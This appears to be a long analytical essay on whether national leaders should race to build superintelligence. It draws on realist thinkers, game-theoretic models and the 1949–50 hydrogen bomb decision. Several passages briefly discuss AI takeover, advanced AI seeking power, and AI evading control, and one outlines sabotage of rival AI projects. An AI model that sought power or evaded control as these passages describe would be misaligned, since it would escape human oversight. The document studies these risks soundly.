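George Kennan, the diplomat who shaped the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, gave priority to the nation but hated crusades. In *Morality and Foreign Policy*, Kennan (1985) wrote, "Government is an agent, not a principal." Like a lawyer, it must serve the interests of the people it represents, not the moral impulses that some of them feel. He listed these interests as military security, the integrity of political life and the well-being of the people, and thought a government needed no moral justification for pursuing them.

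Kennan's argument resembles the argument that a leader's mandate requires racing, but he added the condition that the nation's idea of its security must be "reasonably, not extravagantly, conceived". He argued that no country could be completely secure in a world with nuclear weapons, and that a government that treated other countries' security as less legitimate than its own would deserve moral criticism after all. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". That aim is hard to reconcile with Kennan's condition, because a country that another dominates is not secure. A lead only large enough to deter attack could meet the condition.

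Kennan also distrusted policies whose main effect was to make Americans feel noble. A president who announced a pause in AI development and did nothing to verify that anyone else had paused would be open to this criticism. But supporters of racing can be moralists too, and the realist warning against crusades applies equally to a race for the sake of freedom. One of Aschenbrenner's essays is called "The Free World Must Prevail". In 2024 Dario Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI to bring about an "eternal 1991", in which they kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that such talk gives China and Russia good reason to fear for their security.

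### Weber's ethic of responsibility

Both sides of the AI debate can quote the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture "Politics as a Vocation", Weber distinguished an ethic of conviction, which means doing what is right in itself and leaving the results to God, from an ethic of responsibility, which means answering for the foreseeable results, including those that depend on other people's faults. Weber thought politicians needed the ethic of responsibility because they use force. Michael Walzer later took up the same problem in his writing on dirty hands.

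Supporters of racing can say that a president who stops alone and then blames China for taking advantage is acting from conviction, whereas a responsible president would have expected China to do so. Critics can also accuse a president of acting from conviction if he declares that America must win and leaves the danger of losing control of AI to the engineers. In their view, responsibility would mean answering for an accident and for any Chinese acceleration that American policy provoked.

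Weber also thought that politicians must plan for ordinary human failings and have no right to assume that people are good. That counts equally against relying on a rival's unverified promises and against assuming that American companies will remain careful when the government is telling them to hurry.

Weber does not say which danger is worse, and he denied that any ethical theory could settle when a good purpose justifies dangerous means. Wolfers read him as implicitly asking leaders to choose the least harmful course. Even on that reading, a leader has to know whose harm counts, and Weber, a German nationalist, would probably have put Germans first.

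### Whether leaders really have no choice

The political scientist Wolfers accepted that states face real danger but argued that their decisions are still open to moral judgement. Leaders who say that necessity made them risk a war have chosen to accept that risk for some extra security, and they may be right to do so. But necessity is seldom as complete as they claim, because relations between states range from close friendship to deadly hostility, and few decisions concern immediate survival. Wolfers quotes Winston Churchill, who was no pacifist, as writing that people who patiently seek compromise may be right in most cases, and not only morally.

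The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann similarly describes international relations as "a domain of moral choice", in which states select their own goals. Survival can be one of these goals, because a government may use the word to mean the lives of its people, its independence or its rank in the world. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, questions the habit of treating survival as a self-evident starting point for politics. If the United States fell to second place in AI, it would lose its rank well before Americans lost their lives.

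A president who says "we have no choice but to race" usually means something like "we would rather risk a catastrophe than let China get ahead". Stating the choice this way lets citizens ask how large each risk is and whether better laboratory security would reduce the danger with fewer drawbacks. Under Wolfers's argument, racing may still be the better choice.

### Sidgwick against exempting leaders

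The English philosopher Sidgwick attacked what he called "national egoism" in *Public Morality*, a paper he read to a Cambridge essay club in January 1897. He found the plainest statements of this view among German writers such as Rümelin, who held that preserving the state "justifies every sacrifice, and is superior to every moral rule".

As a utilitarian, Sidgwick thought the end always justifies the means, as long as the end is everyone's well-being. He objected to counting only the well-being of one's compatriots. He could see a case for pure selfishness, but none for the view that people must sacrifice themselves for their compatriots while neither they nor their compatriots owe anything similar to the rest of humanity. People can believe in special duties to compatriots without accepting Rümelin's view, which leaves outsiders with no claims at all.

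Sidgwick also predicted that the exemption would spread. A government allowed to lie and cheat for the nation's sake would soon do so to stay in power, and parties and classes would claim the same freedom. Superintelligence would make this worse because, as Katzke and Futerman argue, the few people who controlled it could stage a coup far more easily.

Sidgwick allowed states more freedom to defend themselves than individuals have. If another state's past conduct shows that it will not keep the rules, a government may answer deceit with deceit, and may strike first if it reasonably thinks an attack is imminent. But it may break its word only in urgent need, since merely copying a rival's bad behaviour sets a bad precedent. China's record might therefore justify an American president in demanding intrusive inspections or withholding chips, but it would not justify endangering Nigerians, who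 have broken no promises to the United States.

Sidgwick also considered the argument that governments are like trustees and so may not take risks for strangers that a good individual would take. He thought it had some force, but only "within a very narrow range", because trustees must still be just and states rarely have to be generous at their own expense. If a state did have to take such a risk, he thought public support could make it right. On his view, a president who believed that stopping unilaterally would make citizens less safe but protect the world should try to persuade the public first.

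### How nuclear weapons changed realism

John Herz, another German-born scholar in the United States, came to doubt the usual realist assumption that a strong state could protect its people. In 1950 he named the security dilemma, in which a state arms to feel safe, frightens its neighbours into arming and ends up no safer. In 1957 he argued that people had given their loyalty to territorial states because borders and armies protected them like a hard shell. Bombers and missiles could now pass over that shell, so even the most powerful country could not protect its people from destruction.

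In 1958 Morgenthau wrote that the pursuit of national interests was "incompatible with modern technology, which requires supranational political organization". States would have to give up some sovereignty "in the national interest of all nations". According to Beardsworth, Morgenthau never worked out how they could do this. He did explain that they had failed so far because the Soviet Union would not accept international control of atomic power, while the United States wanted both to remove the danger and to keep its advantage. Niebuhr had concluded even earlier that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he suggested nothing beyond peaceful coexistence.

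By 1985 Kennan thought the world faced two supreme dangers, war between industrial powers and the ruin of the natural environment. Short of nuclear war, he wrote, the worst the Soviet Union could do to Americans would be "a far smaller tragedy" than failing to prevent these. He argued this first from the national interest and then from morality, adding that there was something sacrilegious in staking the whole human world on the rivalries of a single generation.

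Kennan's argument becomes a realist case for restraint in AI if China replaces the Soviet Union and loss of control replaces nuclear war. But a leader today has to act on much weaker evidence, because nobody has seen a full loss of control, whereas everyone had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima. A country might also be able to win an AI race, unlike a nuclear war. AI might even restore Herz's hard shell, for example by making a reliable missile defence possible. A realist could therefore hope that a lead in AI would give citizens the protection that nuclear weapons took away.

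The later history of nuclear weapons also gives realists a reason to discount the gloomier predictions. States kept their sovereignty, no nuclear war followed, and Herz conceded in 1968 that the territorial state was lasting better than he had expected. Rendall and colleagues, by contrast, think deterrence is almost certain to fail eventually, and that its success so far has made governments complacent, as an early success in controlling AI might.

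States can give up sovereignty without creating a world government. Daniel Deudney, whose work Beardsworth discusses, suggested a system of shared keys that would prevent any state from launching nuclear weapons alone. A similar system for AI might require two governments to approve the largest training runs. It would probably work only for a time, since better algorithms are likely to eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

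### Whether a threat to humanity is a threat to the nation

The political scientist Nathan Sears extended the nuclear argument to every human-made danger that could end civilisation. His *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a security policy centred on humanity's survival. He later argued to realists that any threat to humanity's existence also threatens every nation's existence, since no nation can outlive humanity. States that put survival first should therefore work to remove such threats, and their failure to do so is a problem for realist theory. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, similarly argues that nuclear powers undermine the main purpose of national security by neglecting humanity's survival.

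Katzke and Futerman agree with Sears that human extinction would destroy every nation, but deny that a realist state must therefore avoid the danger, because it may face another threat that is more likely. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. It sees a 20 per cent chance that, if it holds back, China will develop superintelligence and either lose control of it or gain a decisive military advantage. A state that regards these outcomes as equally bad will go ahead.

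The example depends heavily on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. American restraint would then mean a 2 per cent chance of extinction and an 18 per cent chance of Chinese dominance. The United States would still do slightly better by going ahead if dominance were half as bad as extinction, but it would do better by holding back if dominance were a third as bad. For people in countries that China would leave alone, the American decision to go ahead would raise the risk of extinction from 2 to 10 per cent.

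People have disagreed about how bad domination would be. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied that it was worse than death. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, said that he would rather accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman argue that even a purely self-interested state that rejects Compton's view could hold back if an agreement made Chinese development of advanced AI unlikely enough. In their example, an agreement that cut the chance of Chinese development from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would reverse the American decision. They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers joint restraint if it can trust the other.

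### The realist case for keeping a lead

Such an agreement may be very hard to reach. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily measure what an AI system can do, and a thief can copy the system quickly. No court or police force would punish a state that cheated. Even if China's present leaders are sincere, they may change their minds or lose power. According to *War and International Politics*, an article in *International Security*, competition between China, Russia and the United States is "back with a vengeance", and war is the dominant feature of international life. A president who accepts that view should expect any AI advantage to have military uses.

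A realist can add that arming against a harmless rival wastes money, while a country that trusts a dangerous rival with superintelligence may never recover. A lead also helps in negotiations, because a rival that expects to overtake a country soon has little reason to accept limits. Allies such as Japan and South Korea also depend on American strength. States have conquered weaker states throughout history, whereas loss of control over AI is still a prediction. A president who gave up a lead to avoid a danger that never came could leave citizens and allies under another government's power.

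This is a strong case for keeping a lead, but a weaker one for racing to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman point out that a country can maintain a general technological advantage without trying to build superintelligence first. Parrack estimates that the United States has enough computing power to do this while slowing its research. The comparison of mistakes also changes, because an unnecessary rush to superintelligence could be fatal, while an unnecessary tank only wastes money.

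### The three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would bring three dangers: being overtaken, war and loss of control. Realists have worried about the first two since long before AI.

A race could make war more likely by speeding up military decisions and tempting governments to automate nuclear launches, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. Because AI is hard to measure, two governments could each believe they would win a war. A government that saw its rival pulling ahead might attack before it was too late. Katzke and Futerman describe a trap for the leading country, in which the rival keeps up if its spies can steal the leader's work and has more reason to bomb the leader's data centres if they cannot.

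The danger of a deliberate attack is easy to exaggerate. Rendall and colleagues themselves doubt that China or the United States would readily attack a nuclear-armed rival over a programme that many officials still regard as science fiction. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But mistaken fears could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The United States has risked nuclear war before, over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

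Realists' own theory gives them a reason to worry about losing control of advanced AI. Realists expect states to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues note that AI researchers give a similar reason for expecting advanced AI to seek power, whatever its goals. If a country won the race, the AI might then become the dominant power instead of the country's government.

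Even a leader who distrusts China has a selfish reason to share safety research with it, as the United States did when it told the Soviet Union about nuclear safety devices. If one country finds a way to control advanced AI and publishes it, others will probably use it. But some safety methods also make AI more useful, and sharing those could help China catch up. A prudent leader could begin with methods for detecting dangerous behaviour and shutting systems down, which are less likely to help it do so.

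## Formal models of whether racing serves the citizens

A leader who cared only about compatriots would still have to work out whether racing was good for them, and a trustee's duty of care would require a serious attempt. The trade-off between foreign dominance and catastrophe reduces to a simple test. Racing pays if

*g* × *D* > *p* × *L*

Here *g* is the reduction in the chance of rival dominance (not the pension trustee's *g*), *D* is what citizens would lose under that dominance, *p* is the added chance of catastrophe, and *L* is what they would lose in a catastrophe.

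Setting *L* at 1 makes *D* a fraction of losing everything. Suppose, for illustration, that racing cuts the chance of dominance by 30 percentage points and adds 5 points to the chance of catastrophe. If dominance would destroy a fifth of the value of citizens' lives, racing serves them, because the expected gain of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 exceeds the expected loss of 0.05. If dominance would destroy only a tenth, the gain falls to 0.03 and racing does not serve them. Two advisers who agree on every fact about AI could therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about how bad life under a foreign power would be.

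Some people would object to giving *L* any finite value. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) treats irreversible ruin as an infinite harm, which no finite gain can offset. On that view, racing would fail the test however small *p* was. But a leader in an AI race may have no option free of the risk of ruin, since the rival could cause the catastrophe instead. If every option has an infinite expected loss, the leader can't rank them by expected loss and has to choose whichever makes ruin least likely.

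### Counting outsiders

Each percentage point of added extinction risk means about 3.4 million expected deaths in the United States and 82 million worldwide, so the five points added in the illustrative race mean about 17 million expected deaths in the United States and 410 million worldwide.

The gain from racing can also be measured in lives. If a rival's dominance would destroy a fifth of the value of each American's life, then cutting its probability by 30 points is worth about 20.4 million American lives. After subtracting their own expected deaths, Americans gain the equivalent of 3.4 million lives, while outsiders face 393 million expected deaths. If the rival would have left those outsiders alone, a leader who gave each of them even a hundredth of the weight of a citizen should not race.

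The result is very different if China would have dominated everyone. Outsiders who would also lose a fifth of the value of their lives under China, and nothing under the United States, gain from an American victory at the same rate as Americans. But few outsiders would accept that they would lose nothing under the United States. Their gain depends on how much worse Chinese dominance would be for them than American dominance, and for many countries the difference may be small.

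### The four worlds of Roussel and colleagues

The simple test takes *g* and *p* as given. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tries to derive them from the choices of two states, and asks when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a state's own interest. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support.

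In the model, each state either races or pauses. Pausing means stopping long enough to make the technology safe, after which one of the states still builds it. The model therefore compares a fast, dangerous contest with a slow, safe one, and does not cover the case where no one ever builds superintelligence.

Four variables determine what each state should do, three of which are defined here. The *capability gap* combines computing power, research progress and national income into a measure of how far one state leads the other. The *winner's advantage* runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing. The *cost of uncontrolled AI* is how bad a catastrophe would be for both states, whichever caused it, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Earlier work by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman capped this harm at the value of winning, but Roussel and colleagues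 allow it to be greater.

The last variable is *technological uncertainty*. When it is low, even a slight lead makes victory nearly certain, and when it is high, the outcome depends more on luck. The paper describes it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but the formulas don't quite capture that, because in them one of the two states always builds superintelligence.

They also assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a disaster close to that scale. An older survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome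 at 31 per cent.

Fifteen per cent is a reasonable choice from that range, but the surveys cover the total danger from advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause removes all of that danger, so they attribute all of it to hurrying.

Depending on the four variables, the two states end up in one of four worlds:

- In *Safe Harmony*, catastrophe would be so costly that both states pause.
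- In *Preemption*, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe.
- In *Trust*, each state wants to pause if the other does and to race if the other does.
- In *Subversion*, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the lagging state races because it sees a chance to overtake.

### One case worked through

The appendix to the paper gives formulas that make it possible to follow a single case from start to finish. Take two equally capable states, a winner's advantage of 1 and an uncertainty of 0.1. If both follow the same policy, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races while the other pauses gets a boost, equal to the safety it gives up (0.15) divided by the uncertainty (0.1), or 1.5. The formula turns that boost into an 82 per cent chance of winning. Applying the 15 per cent risk to any racer that wins gives these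 results for one of the two states:

| Own policy | Rival's policy | Safe win | Rival dominates | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

The simple test can now use derived numbers. If the rival pauses, racing lowers the chance of dominance by 31.8 percentage points and raises the chance of catastrophe by 12.3. Racing therefore serves citizens only if dominance would be more than 39 per cent as bad as catastrophe, when both are measured as losses relative to a safe win.

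If the rival races, the case for racing is much stronger. The rival would probably win if unopposed and bring the danger with it, so joining the race raises the chance of catastrophe by only 2.7 percentage points while cutting the chance of dominance by 27 points. Racing is the better choice if dominance would be more than about 10 per cent as bad as catastrophe.

On the paper's scale, the two thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. States are in Preemption below 1.59, Trust between the two, and Safe Harmony above 8.86. A leader who thinks foreign dominance would be a quarter as bad as everyone's death is at 3, well inside Trust. Purely for the citizens' sake, that leader should pause if the rival will pause and race if it won't.

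The United States is probably ahead of China, so the case of equal states may not fit. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to cut corners peaks when states are neck and neck, but their formulas show that a mutual pause can be harder to sustain between unequal states. If one state has a 73 per cent chance of winning when both follow the same policy, a mutual pause holds only when the cost is above 2.79, compared with 1.59 for equal states. The obstacle is the lagging state, which can raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent by sprinting while the leader pauses.

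If the front-runner has a larger lead, with an 88 per cent chance of winning, it should pause once the cost exceeds 1.35, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard keeps racing until the cost reaches 3.56. The hard part for a president with that lead would be giving China a reason to stop, and sharing the benefits of AI could provide one. If the loser kept 30 per cent of the value of winning, the laggard would stop racing at a cost of 2.19 instead of 3.56.

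### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets a larger prize than the second, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss. If its rival stays at the baseline, a country gains by accelerating when the added chance of being first, multiplied by the difference between the two prizes, is greater than the shared loss. This condition is the same as the simple test, with different names for the quantities.

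Suppose acceleration raises a country's chance of being first by 30 percentage points, and the first prize is worth 6 units more than the second. The temptation to accelerate is then worth 1.8 units (0.3 × 6). If the shared cost is 1 unit, both countries accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the shared cost is 3 units, the game is a coordination game. Both countries would prefer that neither accelerate, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to.

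Abraham and colleagues assume that the shared danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once the rival has accelerated, a country that follows adds nothing to the danger, so following is always the better choice, however terrible the catastrophe would be. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on who wins, so a cautious country prevents a catastrophe by winning, and a severe enough catastrophe can justify pausing alone. If two reckless projects can each fail separately, even that model understates what one country's restraint would achieve. Whether unilateral restraint could ever serve citizens therefore depends on Abraham and colleagues' assumption, which they acknowledge could be wrong and which nobody has the evidence to settle.

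They also study a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. In the case above, where the temptation exceeds the cost by 0.8, a 10 per cent chance of AGI arriving each round makes restraint stable as long as joint caution earns at least 0.09 units more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, caution must earn at least 0.8 units more. So countries that think AGI is close find it harder to cooperate. Caution probably would not earn more anyway, since a country that accelerates alone can usually expect better products sooner.

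Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and revise it step by step. Each state gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4, and the other gets 0.

They first lower the value of a joint race from 2 to 1. They list five ways it could end in catastrophe: AI takeover, misuse of obedient AI, preventive war, an accumulation of smaller disruptions, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work to make AI obedient would directly address only the first. Much safety research also consists of tests that detect danger, and a warning is of little use to a developer who would lose too much by stopping.

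Next they lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because a narrow lead may not bring dominance. The winner might need AI that is many generations ahead of its rival's, and the rival could steal the system or sabotage the project before the gap grew that wide. Finally they raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, since states that cooperate could share safety research and reduce the risk of war. Joint restraint is now the best outcome for both states, and neither gains by racing while the other holds back.

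The last step is the weakest because the 5 points partly assume that diplomacy will succeed. Two states that merely refrain from racing do not automatically get the benefits of active cooperation. On the other hand, the authors leave the risk of catastrophe out of the payoff for racing alone, which makes racing look better. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, because they think no such rival exists.

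Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is the same kind of game, but its payoffs favour joint restraint much more strongly. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. On these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too. That threshold rises to 33 per cent on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final payoffs, and to about 48 per cent in the worked case from Roussel and colleagues, with a cost of 3.

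Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to rely only on the order of their numbers, whose sizes are illustrative. The order is enough to show that a situation is a trust dilemma, but a president deciding whether to trust Beijing also needs to know the actual sizes.

Inspection can raise trust, but Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman found that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance often reveals military secrets too. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work and think superintelligence is a favourable case. A project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and governments could keep those centres separate from the computers their armed forces use.

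Vaynman herself is less hopeful about AI in general. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), she and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that would make military AI recognisable. Katzke and Futerman agree that a treaty on all AI would fail. Their optimism depends on inspectors being able to distinguish a superintelligence project from a very large commercial one.

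### Companies that race at a loss

All these models treat a state as a single player, although private companies do most AI development. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. A president therefore can't infer from companies' enthusiasm that the race is good for them, let alone for the country. In this model, mergers, limits on resources and cautious public projects can improve outcomes in some circumstances.

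*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. In one equilibrium, firms that are level with each other both pause if they are only a little past the safe point but race if they are far past it, probably because safety research would take too long to catch up for waiting to be worthwhile. Racing at full speed remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. If governments behave similarly, a leader who plans to race now and slow down later may find that it is too late to slow down.

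National leaders also have interests that differ from the nation's. Roussel and colleagues mention that a governing party in the United States plays its own game, with a presidential election every four years. Announcing a lead in AI before an election helps the party in power. If its policy makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, the catastrophe would probably happen, if at all, when someone else is in power.

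### Whether speed could make the world safer

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster AI development could reduce danger, whereas in the models discussed so far it always adds to it. She thinks the riskiest time is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and that faster development would shorten this period. The United States and the Soviet Union were similarly uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Once developed, AGI might help prevent wars by showing leaders how a blockade or sanctions would probably play out, including how the other side might interpret them.

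War is one of the catastrophes that *p* covers in the simple test, so a faster race might make *p* smaller or even negative. But Kreps defends speed only where governments can see enough of one another's progress, through published test results and records of computing use, to form accurate expectations. Kreps admits that a state that opened up while its rival stayed secret could be at a disadvantage. A government racing to dominate its rival has a strong reason to stay secret, so the argument gives little support to that kind of racing. It does count against a badly designed pause, in which both sides stop announcing results but continue the work in private.

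Miles Brundage, who writes in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the problem. Companies used to hold back new models for months of testing, but Brundage notes that outside testers now often get days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage and Kreps also differ about timing. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, which would leave little of the uncertain period to shorten.

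### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might also be unable to win the race because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the great powers are already in this situation. If one state seemed close to superintelligence, its rivals would fear both its success and its failure, and would act before finding out which would happen. They could start by spying, then secretly corrupt the AI's training, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort fire missiles at the data centre. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

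Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, because hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues also estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. They therefore reject an American project to monopolise superintelligence. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

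If they are right, racing does less for citizens than it seems to. A project that rivals will disable before it succeeds barely reduces the chance of foreign dominance, so *g* is small, and it adds a risk of war to *p*. A leader could instead protect citizens by keeping the ability to disable a rival's project, which does not require being first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such deterrence might gain time but doubt it would last. Missiles can destroy data centres but not knowledge of more efficient algorithms. If both sides became good at defending their computers against cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain, and a mistaken report about a hidden project could start a war between nuclear powers. Deterrence also works only if leaders on both sides believe in it, and a leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy might not.

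Hendrycks and colleagues fear that without such restraint officials could accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the first atomic bomb test, which some physicists still worried after Germany's defeat might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. For today's population, that chance of extinction means about 1,000 expected American deaths and 25,000 worldwide. The 5 percentage points of risk in the illustrative race are nearly 17,000 times Compton's limit.

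### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

A leader can take such risks seriously without a theory about humanity's distant future. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) find that standard cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for ordinary public spending, implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk than they do. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future, also argue that governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley think one prominent longtermist argument proves too much, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today for tiny reductions in risk, and democratic governments can't base policy on that.

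American agencies typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that rough measure, a cut of 0.01 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe that would kill every American is worth about $340 billion, because it prevents 34,000 expected American deaths. The method becomes unreliable for larger risks because people can't pay more than they have. By this method, a cut of a full percentage point would be worth $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

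This is a strong argument for spending on safety research, laboratory security and verification, even for a leader who gives outsiders no weight. It is a weaker argument for slowing down, because slowing down may raise the chance of foreign dominance, and agencies have no standard figure for that. Spending on safety can also strengthen the case for racing. In the illustrative example, racing failed when dominance would destroy a tenth of the value of citizens' lives, because the expected benefit of 0.03 was less than the added risk of 0.05. If safety research lowered the added risk from 5 points to 2, racing would pass.

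### What no model can supply

Small changes in the inputs change the results a lot. In the worked case for two equal states, with a 15 per cent risk from racing and an uncertainty of 0.1, racing against a paused rival is worthwhile if dominance would be more than 39 per cent as bad as catastrophe. If the risk is 5 per cent, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. If the risk stays at 15 per cent but luck matters more, with an uncertainty of 0.2, it rises to 57 per cent. Serious people's views of how bad dominance would be fall both above and below all three thresholds.

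The inputs also depend on one another. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would probably bring military dominance only if it improved very quickly, since slow progress would give rivals time to copy it or attack. But developers would also find it hardest to keep control if it improved that quickly. An adviser who raises *g* because they expect AI to advance suddenly should therefore raise *p* as well, but advocates of racing often raise only *g*.

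Better evidence could narrow the range for some of these numbers. Researchers can study how often AI systems evade control, and intelligence agencies can estimate how far behind a rival is. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' perception of the danger is already shifting, and cite open letters, polls and international summits since 2023. They say people now think a disaster would be worse, but most of their evidence concerns how likely people think it is, which their model fixes at 15 per cent. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plain-language account of the model from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, they accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the danger.

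No experiment can establish *D*, because it depends partly on facts, such as whether a dominant China would govern other countries or merely outcompete them, and partly on how much people value self-government compared with staying alive. Sears points out that no nation can outlive humanity, so *L* is as large as any national loss could be, but this does not determine *D*. Citizens disagree about *D*, and an average of their answers would hide the difference between someone who would rather die than live under a dictatorship and someone who has lived under one and raised a family there.

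Formal models also cannot determine how much an outsider's life should count or whether a leader may endanger it. A leader who believes that outsiders have a right not to be exposed to such a risk would reject the race in the example even if the gain to Americans were ten times as large.

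## Historical cases: leaders who chose advantage or restraint

Leaders have faced similar choices before, usually without estimates of the chance of ruin or of how bad a rival's victory would be. Harry Truman pursued the hydrogen bomb against the advice of his government's leading atomic scientists. Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev cut his army without waiting for NATO to do the same. During the COVID-19 pandemic, rich countries kept vaccines that people elsewhere needed more.

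### Truman and the hydrogen bomb, 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, ending a monopoly that many Americans had counted on to offset larger communist armies. Some physicists and politicians, most persistently Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb. This "Super" would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

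The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to make an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met for two days in October, and none of the eight members present supported the idea. They also recommended studying how to produce more uranium and plutonium, and making atomic bombs suitable for the battlefield, so they were not against nuclear weapons in general. They gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years.

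Six of the eight, including Oppenheimer, said that the United States should never build the Super. Engineers could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding cheap fuel, so it might become "a weapon of genocide", and the fallout from even a few might harm the whole world. The six also argued from national interest that if the Soviet Union used a Super against Americans, the existing stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

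Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate opinion, in which they called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They thought nobody who believed in human dignity could justify using it on a person, "even if he happens to be a resident of an enemy country". Their objection applied to enemy civilians as well as bystanders. They wanted the president to say publicly that starting the programme would be wrong, and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build such weapons. They expected the United States to be able to detect a Soviet test even without inspectors.

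In November 1949, Truman received the Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a "Super" Bomb*. The five commissioners agreed on most of the facts. The Russians could probably build a Super in about the same time as the Americans. Perhaps ten of the bombs might pollute the earth's atmosphere dangerously. By 1956 the weapon might not greatly increase the area that the United States could destroy. It might also threaten the United States more than Russia, because a very large bomb could arrive by ship.

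They still split three to two. Chairman David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth opposed going ahead. Smyth pointed out that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than one to go ahead at full speed. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control, then build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Dean thought a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly and worry Western Europe, with no good effect on the Kremlin.

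The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the defence secretary that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union alone to have the hydrogen bomb. They thought military considerations decisively outweighed any moral objections, and that American restraint would not stop other countries from developing it. Strauss, in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued more generally that a country should not unilaterally renounce any weapon an enemy can reasonably be expected to have.

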